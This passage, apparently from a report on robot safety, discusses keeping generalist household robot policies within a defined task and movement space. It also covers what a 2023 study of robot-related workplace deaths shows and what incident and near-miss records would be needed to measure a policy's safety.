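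The regulation also requires that the control system of a self-evolving, autonomous machine keep it within its defined task and movement space. The movement space is easy to express as a limit on where the arm may go, which a safety filter or a rated stop can enforce. The task is harder to define, because "household work" would permit almost anything, while a list of 50 approved jobs would give up much of what makes the policy general. Tests like those at Toyota or in RoboColosseum could support a claim about the 50 jobs if the maker repeats them after each change to the policy.

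### What accident records cover

Trials can't establish very low rates of harm, so records from robots in use would be the natural next source of evidence. Such records exist for conventional robots, and Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths. Most involved stationary robots, and in 78% of cases the robot struck the person while moving under its own power, often during maintenance.

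Those deaths are weak evidence of how a VLA would behave in a kitchen. The robots mostly repeated fixed movements, and people were usually safe until they entered the robot's space. A household robot shares its space with people all day, and its movements depend on what it sees and hears. A count of deaths also doesn't include the hours the robots worked, so it can't give an hourly rate to compare with the levels in ISO 13849-1.

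A useful record for generalist policies would need those hours, the software version, the command, the camera video and every time a person or a safety system stopped the robot. Near misses matter because they are far more common than injuries. If a fleet has one injury for every 100 emergency stops, developers can detect a worse policy from a change in the number of stops long before they could detect it from injuries. A new policy may also change that ratio, so developers would still have to look at what caused the stops.
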